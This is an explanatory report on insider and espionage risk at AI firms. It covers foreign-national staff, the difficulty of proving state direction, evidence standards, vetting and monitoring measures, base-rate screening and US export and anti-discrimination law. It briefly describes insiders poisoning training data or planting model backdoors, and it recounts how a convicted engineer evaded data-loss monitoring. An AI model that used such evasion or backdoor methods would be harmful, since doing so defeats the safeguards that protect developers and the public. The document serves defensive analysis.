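# Foreign-National Employees and Insider Risk at AI Firms: How Allegations of State Direction Are Investigated and Why They Are Hard to Verify

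## What does it mean to say that an employee acts for a state?

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ many foreign citizens, and some governments want what those companies know. A firm that suspects an employee of passing secrets abroad can often show from its own records that the person took something, but seldom who, if anyone, asked for it.

An insider is anyone an organisation has given access to its systems, premises or plans, including contractors and interns. Insider risk is the chance that such a person harms the organisation, on purpose or not. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) summarises US government policy as focusing on misuse of access that could damage national security, government operations or the protection of sensitive information. A foreign national is someone who is not a citizen of the country where the firm operates. US law counts some foreign nationals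 as "US persons", including permanent residents such as a Chinese citizen with a green card.

### What an AI firm holds

The most discussed asset is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers of closed models spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their weights. The report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

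A state might also want source code, the designs of chips and data centres, and business plans, such as which models a firm means to train next and what it will spend on them. Training methods, the techniques that let a firm get a better model out of the same hardware, are another possible target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that improved methods for language models halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that acquires two years of such improvements can do with one chip what would otherwise take about eight.

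A firm can lock down the servers that hold its model weights, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence work, meaning recruitment and elicitation, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of resources.

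A copied file usually leaves a trace, such as an upload record or a document on a personal laptop, and a court can order its return. An engineer who explains a training technique over dinner leaves no such record, and the knowledge can't be taken back. There may also be no wrongdoing to find, since people who change jobs lawfully take their general skill with them, and the line between that skill and an employer's secrets is often blurred. Public cases therefore disproportionately involve people who moved files, and they probably understate how much knowledge spreads in other ways.

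An insider can also do damage without taking anything. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, lists planting triggers and poisoning training data among the things that legitimate access makes easier. It also cites press reports of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a company's model training, and its account of the case involves no government.

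### Who works there

The most quoted figures on the workforce come from MacroPolo, a US think tank that closed in 2025. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions were of Chinese origin and 37% were of American origin, up from 27% and 31% in 2019. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, reports these figures in *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* (2025).

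Both "top" and "origin" have narrow meanings here. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) defines a top researcher as an author of a paper accepted at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions that year, and treats this group as roughly the best fifth of the field. Origin is the country of a person's first degree, regardless of birthplace or citizenship, so someone who went to college in Beijing and became a US citizen twenty years ago counts as Chinese. The institutions include universities as well as companies.

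The 38% figure is not a share of AI firms' employees or of foreign nationals, though journalists have used it as if it were. For example, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in 2026 that almost 40% of employees at US AI laboratories were Chinese.

Newer counts give a similar share but disagree on the trend. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published on 23 September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang analysed more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and found that the share of US-based researchers with a Chinese first degree had risen by four percentage points since 2022. That increase should not be added to MacroPolo's 38%, because the two datasets differ. Ma and Yang put 46% of top researchers worldwide in the United States in 2022, while MacroPolo put 42% there. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to almost 4,000 authors from the same 2025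 conference and found about 35% with a Chinese first degree and as many with an American one.

The Economist also cautioned that NeurIPS may not represent the field, since the leading American laboratories publish less than they used to. It found a much lower share at OpenAI, where 15% of the 483 people credited on GPT-5, a list that includes marketing and design staff, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. By contrast, a leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China. The share evidently varies a good deal from team to team.

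Figures by citizenship are scarcer. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates. Many such researchers stay in the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers with undergraduate degrees from China who worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones.

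If a third of the people with access to a stolen document share a trait, an investigator can use that trait to cut the list of suspects to a third at best, and only if there is some independent reason to think the culprit has it.

### Degrees of state involvement

State direction means that a government, or someone acting for it, asked, paid or pressed a person to do the act. State benefit means that the act would help a government, whether or not the government knew of it. Several cases fall between an engineer on an intelligence service's payroll and an engineer who only wants a better job. The examples below are invented.

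| Degree of involvement | Example | Did a state ask for the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasked and paid | An intelligence officer pays an engineer for each internal document on training methods. | Yes |
| Pressed through relatives | Officials visit an engineer's parents, and the engineer learns that the family business depends on a favour. | Yes |
| Recruited by a talent programme | A researcher accepts a government-funded laboratory abroad and brings a former employer's code along. | It asked for the person; whether it asked for the code needs separate proof |
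| Volunteering in hope of reward | An engineer copies chip designs, then offers them to a ministry in the hope of a grant. | No, at least at first |
| Selling to a private firm abroad | An engineer sells data-centre plans to a foreign start-up with private investors. | No, unless a government controls the firm or sits behind the purchase |
| No state at all | An engineer takes source code to a competitor across town. | No |

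The middle rows are the hardest to judge. A talent programme is a government scheme that offers money, posts or laboratory space to attract skilled people or their companies. China's Qiming Plan, according to The Economist, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Accepting such an offer can be an ordinary career move. The government may or may not expect recruits to bring their old employer's files, and an application form will rarely show which.

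A person's position on the scale can also change. An engineer might copy files in March with a start-up in mind, approach a ministry in June and take instructions from an intelligence officer by September. Whether that engineer "acted for a state" depends on which month's conduct is at issue. Companies can be hard to classify too. US law uses the term "foreign instrumentality" for a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs, and a buyer that looks private may turn out to be one.

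### How recruiters make contact

On 3 June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a joint bulletin on the use of job sites to recruit insiders (MI5, *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin*, 2026). It was their first joint bulletin of its kind, and the agencies spoke of thousands of adverts, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.

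*Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a Five Eyes bulletin, describes recruitment that starts with an ordinary-looking job advert. Officers of China's military intelligence services, or their affiliates, pose as staff of a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm that claims to be based outside China. They advertise for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork and rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. Any interviews take place by video, and the interviewer may probe for government contacts. The applicant writes a trial report on a harmless topic, such as China's bilateral relations or international trade. The "client" then wants more privileged information, and the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging service. Recruits receive from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, through services such as PayPal or Wise or in cryptocurrency, often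 from the account of someone they have never met.

A week later, the FBI and the US Justice Department shut down 13 websites of fake consulting firms, SlashGear reported in *The FBI Warns That Chinese Spies Are Using Job Boards Like LinkedIn*. The Chinese embassy in London called the agencies' warning "purely false" and "malicious slander", according to Outlook India's *How China Is Allegedly Using LinkedIn & Others To Recruit Government Insiders*.

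The targets the agencies listed were holders of security clearances, military personnel, people at the edge of government such as academics and journalists, and anyone with links to the "economic sectors". They did not mention AI firms, but no step in the sequence depends on the target being an official, so an AI engineer looking for consulting work could plausibly be approached in the same way. That is an inference from the method. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for securing AI, offers more direct support by naming insider recruitment and deceptive remote hiring among the ways of getting at AI technology.

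The bulletin suggests that someone can act for a state without being a foreign national or knowing who the client is. The agencies describe the targets as nationals of the Five Eyes countries. On this account, the recruiters want access, and a home citizen who has it is as useful to them as a foreign national. If a recruit didn't know who the client was, an investigator who searched their laptop would find the name of a consultancy, some trial reports and a transfer from a stranger. Neither the employer nor the employee could identify the state direction, even though it was real.

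### Three claims that people run together

Suppose an engineer at an AI firm copies training code to a personal account and two months later joins a start-up in another country. Anyone who says that the engineer spied for that country has made three claims:

- the engineer copied the code;
- a foreign party would gain from it;
- a state directed the copying.

The firm's own logs may be enough to establish whether the employee copied the code. To show that someone abroad would gain from it, an investigator needs to know what the code is worth and where it was going, and a pitch to investors or a job offer might show this. Gain to a foreign company is a weaker claim than gain to a foreign government, and commentators easily confuse the two. Evidence that a state directed the employee would be a message with instructions, a payment traceable to an official, or a witness from the foreign side.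 Most of that evidence is outside the firm, frequently in another country.

People who are confident in the first claim tend to be too confident in the third. A state cannot have directed an act that did not happen, so the third claim can never be more probable than the first, and it is usually much less probable. If an investigator is 95% sure that the engineer took the code, and thinks there is a 25% chance that a state directed the theft if it happened, the probability of a state-directed theft is 0.95 × 0.25, or about 24%.

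A person commits economic espionage by stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The wording of the crime does not require that a state directed the theft. An espionage charge can fail even when the theft conviction stands. Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, reported that in August 2026 a federal judge upheld the former Google engineer Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage. A month earlier, the agenda *AI Security Priorities* had listed Ding's conviction among incidents that showed the danger of infiltration by "state-aligned actors". The jury had by then found that he intended to benefit China, but its verdict did not establish infiltration. Descriptions of the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI should also not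 go beyond what has been proved, since he is awaiting trial and is presumed innocent.

### How sure is sure enough

How much evidence a claim needs depends on what someone wants to do with it. An employer in most US states needs very little, because employment there is generally "at will" and a firm may dismiss a person on suspicion alone, provided that the real reason is not an unlawful one such as national origin. The legal system asks for more as the consequences grow:

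- **Reasonable suspicion** means specific facts that an officer can put into words, more than a hunch. It allows the police to stop and question someone briefly.
- **Probable cause** means a fair probability, on the known facts, that a person committed a crime or that a search will turn up evidence. Judges require it for warrants, and grand juries for an indictment.
- **Preponderance of the evidence** means more likely than not. It decides most civil suits, including a firm's claim that a former employee misused its trade secrets.
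- **Clear and convincing evidence** is a stricter civil standard, which many states apply to allegations of fraud.
- **Proof beyond reasonable doubt** is what a criminal conviction requires, for every element of the crime. Courts generally decline to turn it into a percentage.

News readers most often learn of these cases at the probable cause stage. A grand jury hears the prosecution's evidence and normally nothing from the defence, so an indictment for economic espionage establishes only that the government has a case to argue. Even after a guilty verdict, a judge can enter a judgment of acquittal if the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict.

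Intelligence agencies use a different scale. In the US, Intelligence Community Directive 203 separates the likelihood of a judgment from the analysts' confidence in it. For likelihood, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Confidence can be low, moderate or high, and it describes how good the basis for the judgment is, including the number and reliability of sources and how much the analysts had to assume. An agency could judge that a state very likely tasked a particular engineer, but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant whom the agency cannot check. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

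High confidence is therefore not the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. It does not mean certainty, the person concerned has had no chance to answer, and the judgment may rest on intercepts or informants that the agency will never let a court see. An agency can also be right and still have no evidence that a prosecutor can use. According to Outlook India, MI5 had been warning about Chinese recruitment through LinkedIn since at least 2021. Yet in September 2025 a British prosecution collapsed against two men who were accused of spying on Parliament for China and denied it. Prosecutors said they could not obtain the government evidence they needed that China was a threat to national security.

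## How do AI firms vet and monitor their staff?

AI firms can question applicants, limit what employees can access, and keep records of what they do. A firm that suspects an employee of working for a foreign state has no informants abroad and no power to search anyone's home. Firms publish only some details of their vetting and monitoring, since a full description would help the people they want to stop.

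Two RAND studies describe in more detail what a firm could do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to set out five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same scale to training methods. Both studies estimate what it would take to stop a given attacker, but neither rates a particular firm.

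### Before the first day

A commercial background check in the United States typically confirms an applicant's identity, searches court records and contacts universities and former employers. It catches invented degrees, concealed convictions and some false names. These checks find much less abroad, where a court might not release records to a foreign company and a former employer might not answer. No commercial database lists people who have met an intelligence officer, and an intelligence service looking for a recruit has good reason to choose someone with a clean record. Investigators for a US government security clearance can interview an applicant's acquaintances and consult intelligence files, but a company can't order such an inquiry for ordinary commercial jobs.

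Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026 that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more such applicants (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The filing also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Checks at hiring can sometimes expose a false identity, but they can't detect pressure that begins later.

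Some employers hire outside screening firms. Strider (2025), a company based in Utah, announced a service that checks applicants' e-mail addresses, phone numbers and job histories for signs of fraud, mainly to detect North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs at Western companies. The announcement gives no figures for how many frauds the service catches or how many genuine applicants it flags.

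An older Strider product searches public sources on the Chinese internet. According to *China's suspected IP thieves targeted by US start-up* (Taipei Times, 2022), Strider's executives said they had found two researchers whom China's Youth Thousand Talents Program recruited while they worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The programme offered each a grant of 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and up to 3 million yuan in further subsidies. Both moved to Chinese university laboratories that, the executives said, had ties to the defence industry. Oak Ridge was not a client, and Strider used it only as a demonstration.

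A search of this kind can find a tie that no court record would show, but it reveals much less about what the tie means. The account of the two researchers describes recruitment and relocation, but no stolen files. A Chinese name written in Latin letters can match many people, so each match needs checking against birth dates, employers or publications. A tool that searches Chinese sources will also mostly find people with links to China and miss those working for other governments.

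According to the Taipei Times, Strider pitched its product partly as a way to spot people who might be tempted to steal. The pitch came during a debate about civil liberties, after the US Justice Department had closed a programme on China-related crime amid allegations that it targeted people by ethnicity. Strider said confidentiality agreements prevented it from naming its customers, whose experience might show how well the product works.

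By 2024, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Sequoia Capital had tightened checks on staff and applicants, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Silicon Valley Steps Up Screening of Chinese Employees to Counter Espionage*. The firms checked people of all races, although security experts thought those with family in China were especially open to pressure. A Chinese graduate student at a US university said that many international classmates feared being shut out of cybersecurity jobs. Employment law limits what firms may ask about nationality.

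### Declaring outside interests

Employers commonly ask staff to declare second jobs, company directorships, investments and money from abroad. Oak Ridge requires employees to disclose any "perceived participation" in a foreign recruitment programme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that, at level 4, staff with access to the most sensitive methods report every relationship that could expose them to a conflict of interest or coercion.

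Employees who declare outside work are mostly those with nothing to hide, but some of them may be targets without knowing it. In describing the fake consulting firms it shut down in June 2026, the FBI mentioned large payments for research reports and pressure for "exclusive" or "insider" information, according to Yadav's *‘Fake jobs, consulting gigs’*. An engineer who declares such a client gives the security team a chance to recognise the pattern before the requests become more serious.

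Someone who knows they are working for a foreign intelligence service will leave that client off a disclosure form. The omission may still help the firm later, because it can dismiss an employee for a false declaration without proving theft. The omission is evidence of concealment, but people also hide side jobs because their contracts forbid them.

### Limits on access

In 2025 Anthropic said it would introduce "multiple clearance levels" for staff and role-specific permissions, as NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported. These levels are the company's own and are separate from government clearances. The aim is to let employees open only what their jobs require, so that a spy in the marketing department, for example, could get only marketing plans.

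At RAND's level 3, no more than 100 people could run their own code on a model's weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical.

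Limiting output can greatly slow the theft of a model. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month, when some leading models already took up a terabyte or more. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, and fifty people working together would need 20 months. A thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises firms to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual one. With a tenfold reduction, one person would need about eight years.

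To protect training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing projects into compartments, so that staff in one cannot read another's material. An operative hired by the firm would then learn about one subject at most. The drawback is that AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects. A firm's own AI tools can also undo the separation, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees material that their own accounts cannot open.

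Access limits do nothing about the people who need the access. They are also the people a foreign service would most like to recruit.

### Logs, alerts and second approvals

Monitoring software can model each account's normal behaviour and raise an alert when it changes, such as when someone opens an unfamiliar code repository or downloads far more than usual. Other tools block uploads to personal accounts or copying to a USB stick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place both kinds at level 3, along with random spot checks of desks and devices. Together, these measures are good at catching an employee who copies thousands of files in the week before resigning.

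Monitoring systems are worse at catching employees who copy material slowly and carefully. According to the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, he got around Google's monitoring by pasting text from company files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those to a personal account. The uploads began in 2022, and Google found them at the end of 2023. An employee can also photograph a screen or remember what was on it, and neither leaves an entry in a log.

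Decoy files produce fewer false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. A firm can put a fake copy of its model weights on a server that no employee uses and watch for anyone who opens it. RAND acknowledges that many experts doubt decoy files work. A firm can also give each team a slightly different version of a training recipe, so that a leaked copy shows which team it came from.

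Requiring a second person's approval is a more direct control, since it stops an act instead of recording it. RAND's level 3 includes approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code, and by several people, including a senior executive, for any full copy of the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced two-person authorisation for access to weights. The rule fails if the second person approves without looking, if two insiders cooperate, or if an administrator can override it. It also doesn't cover actions that need no approval, which usually include reading a design document.

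Colleagues can also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that in almost 40% of cases in which a court convicted an employee of taking data, other people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. Both RAND and Anthropic therefore favour programmes that encourage staff to report risks. Because the 40% figure covers only convicted employees, it can't show how often colleagues notice similar behaviour in people who have done nothing wrong. Colleagues may also find someone more suspicious because of their accent.

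### Buildings, travel and departures

According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its superintelligence laboratory in a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would sweep its offices for surveillance devices.

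Locked doors keep out outsiders and curious colleagues, and sweeps can find microphones. OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room and fired an engineer in October 2026. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Sweeps don't show who listened, however, and anyone with the right badge can open a locked door. The Ding indictment alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it appear that Ding was at work while he was in China.

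Travel rules are less common in the public record. RAND's scheme for training methods introduces them only at level 4, where staff need approval for trips to high-risk destinations. Requiring approval lets the firm issue a clean laptop, which would reveal little if border officials seized it, and asking an employee about an undeclared trip may be useful. A rule about destinations doesn't prevent meetings in a third country or by video call, and it most affects employees whose parents live in a high-risk destination, most of whose trips are visits home.

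When someone leaves, the firm can close accounts, collect devices, check recent downloads and use an exit interview to remind the person what they may not share. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put structured exit procedures at level 2, among the inexpensive basic measures, and the experts they consulted rated former employees as a risk that even the least capable attackers could exploit. Checking a device can find files still on it, but not copies made elsewhere a year earlier or anything the person remembers. Yadav reported that the fake consultancies the FBI shut down deliberately approached people who had recently left government or the military or lost their jobs there. A former AI employee may likewise be approached only after the exit interview.

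### Former spies on the payroll

AI start-ups began vetting and monitoring staff late. Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years when John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that some smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all".

The larger laboratories have since hired security staff quickly. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence* reported that Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, counted 33 Anthropic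 hires for counter-intelligence jobs in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's count rose from nine to 22. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit people. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control Risks, helps executives recognise that a chance encounter at a gym or coffee shop may be an approach, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. But these officers no longer have their agencies' files or legal powers, and they may have little authority over senior executives. "Security teams don't have a veto," said Kathy Lavinder, who recruits for security posts. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, estimated that 90% of the companies he knew ignored the risk of a spy getting close to an executive. If he is right, those companies watch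 their engineers more closely than the executives who know the whole strategy.

### RAND's levels and the December 2026 assessments

The levels are cumulative, so a firm at level 3 also does everything in levels 1 and 2. The table lists the main personnel measures.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Staff measures for weights (RAND) | Staff measures added for methods (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) |
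|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic security training | None |
| 2 | One skilled hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Regular training and test phishing e-mails | Exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | A crime group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access | Screening of new hires in sensitive roles, behaviour alerts, spot checks |
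| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state, with up to $10 million | Advanced insider programme, occasional integrity tests | Travel approval, reporting of relationships, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with up to $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone | Government-cleared staff, no remote work |

Level 2 does not address insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 is meant to stop an insider acting alone or for a criminal group. Levels 4 and 5 address employees backed by a foreign intelligence service, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that a planted operative remains difficult to detect even at level 4. Their level 5 would restrict the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single government, which would exclude most foreign nationals. In 2024, RAND judged level 5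 security for weights unachievable.

Some companies refer to RAND's security levels in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a firm will take as its models become more capable. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research. Anthropic uses its own scale. Just before it activated a stricter tier of protection in May 2025, it amended that tier to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders and from insiders whom a state had compromised.

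On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both firms' practices, said they were "not even fully" at level 3, according to Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

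A rating like this involves a good deal of judgement, since RAND says its levels are not a compliance standard. It also covers the whole defence of the weights, from software updates to door locks, so a firm could fall short of level 3 even with excellent staff vetting. But according to Mehta, Anthropic itself acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

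In response to the December report, Anthropic called protecting the most advanced models a national-security challenge. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, the company said it had postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened restrictions on its development computers. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reported that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

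Moving up a level would be expensive. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Rosen told the Financial Times it would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow model development. She also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Commercial checks can't reveal what an intelligence service knows about an applicant, and these assessments would fill part of that gap.

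### What a screen finds in a firm of 5,000

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a firm has 5,000 employees, three of whom are agents of a foreign state. Its screen flags 80% of agents and 2% of everyone else, which would be impressive accuracy for a test of hidden loyalty.

- Agents flagged: 3 × 0.80 = 2.4
- Other employees flagged: 4,997 × 0.02 ≈ 100
- Total flagged: about 102

About two of the 102 flagged people are agents, so a flagged employee has roughly a 1 in 43 chance of being one. The screen would flag 100 people even if the firm had no agents. It also has a 49% chance of missing at least one of the three agents. The screen would have to flag only about one in 2,000 innocent employees for half the flagged people to be agents.

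A flag can justify a discreet look at access logs, but not an accusation. A second check on the 102, just as accurate and based on unrelated evidence, would leave about four people, two of them agents. If both checks flag frequent calls abroad, the second adds nothing, because both will flag the employee who often phones a sick mother in Shanghai.

Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 employees are foreign nationals, including all three agents. Treating nationality itself as the warning sign would put 2,000 people under suspicion to find three. Running the original screen on foreign nationals alone would flag about 42 people, 40 of them innocent. That is fewer than the 102 flagged when everyone is screened, but the improvement depends entirely on the assumption that no agent is a citizen. The Five Eyes bulletin on fake job adverts described the recruitment of citizens of the Five Eyes countries.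 If one of the three agents were a citizen, the narrower screen could not catch them, and an intelligence service that knew the firm screened only foreigners would choose a citizen.

A firm can use output limits, second approvals and upload blocks without guessing who the agent is, because they apply equally to an engineer recruited last month, an executive and a hacker using a stolen password. These controls also produce false alarms, but usually the result is that someone waits an hour for a colleague to approve a file transfer.

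## What may an employer lawfully ask or refuse because of nationality?

A US company that works with sensitive technology may have to find out which of its staff are foreign nationals, but it can break the law by asking in the wrong way or by acting on the answer. Export rules require a government licence before some foreign employees see certain technology. Discrimination rules bar employers from rejecting most people because of their citizenship or national origin. A firm can usually obey both, because the export rules restrict access to information, not hiring, but employers have often misread them as requiring firms to hire only citizens.

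### When a conversation counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern commercial goods and technology, including those with military uses. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, meaning it counts as an export to that person's country even if nothing crosses a border. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen. If an engineer in California explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the firm has exported the design to China.

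"Foreign person" in export law is narrower than "foreign national" because it excludes US persons. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, US nationals, refugees and people with asylum, according to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). Everyone in this group, including a Chinese citizen with a green card, can see controlled technology at a US company without a government licence.

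Weapons and military technical data fall under stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. Under the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security assigns a foreign person to the country that most recently granted them citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where they hold or have ever held citizenship, and to any country where they hold permanent residency. An engineer who grew up in China as a Chinese citizen, became a Canadian citizen and now works in the United States on a visa is Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR.

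A foreign person can do controlled work if the firm obtains a licence. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will be passed on. The firm must keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decide. Exceptions under the EAR remove the licence requirement for nationals of some partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for them.

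### Which AI technology needs a licence

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a control on closed model weights, meaning weights that the developer has not published, for models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. BIS reasoned that after a single leak it would be hard to stop copies spreading. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, with a presumption of refusal and an exception for companies based in certain allied countries.

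The rule would have done little to restrict foreign staff. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule waived the deemed-export licence for "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the listed countries, including the United States. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an American laboratory could have worked on its weights without a licence.

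BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally withdrew the rule and deleted the control on weights on 19 November 2026. No published export rule now specifically controls model weights, so a laboratory does not need a licence merely because a foreign engineer works on them.

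Advanced chips and the technology behind them remain under export control, which affects AI firms that design their own chips. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024) describes an exclusion that lets companies share some chipmaking technology with foreign staff without a licence, unless those staff are nationals of listed countries, including China.

A model's answers can also expose employees to controlled information. According to Just Security, this might happen when an employee tests whether an unreleased model can help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The laboratory cannot always know beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. Just Security recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the responses. It would also exclude Chinese nationals who need a licence from certain weapons-related tests, but not from the models in general.

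BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. On 12 June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

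Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown, calls the letter's legal basis novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The article describes the letter as applying to "foreign persons", which in export law excludes green-card holders, whereas Anthropic's statement refers to "any foreign national". A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If BIS can issue such an order again, a laboratory could lose the use of much of its research staff in an afternoon, even if none of them had done anything suspicious.

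### Whom discrimination law protects

Section 1324b of Title 8 of the U.S. Code (2020), part of the Immigration and Nationality Act, forbids employers with more than three staff from basing hiring and firing decisions on citizenship status. The rule protects only certain groups, mainly US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and recent green-card holders. It does not protect people on work visas. Green-card holders usually become eligible for citizenship after five years, and they lose this protection if they do not apply within six months of becoming eligible.

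This group is slightly smaller than the set of US persons in export law. A Chinese citizen who has held a green card for ten years and never applied for citizenship needs no export licence, but has no claim under this section if a firm says it wants only citizens.

The section has two exceptions that matter to AI firms. An employer may limit a job to citizens when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It may also choose a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen. A laboratory's own worries about espionage do not count as a legal requirement. A firm would therefore find it hard to adopt the RAND proposal to restrict the most sensitive methods to people cleared by one government as a hiring rule, unless a law or government contract required it.

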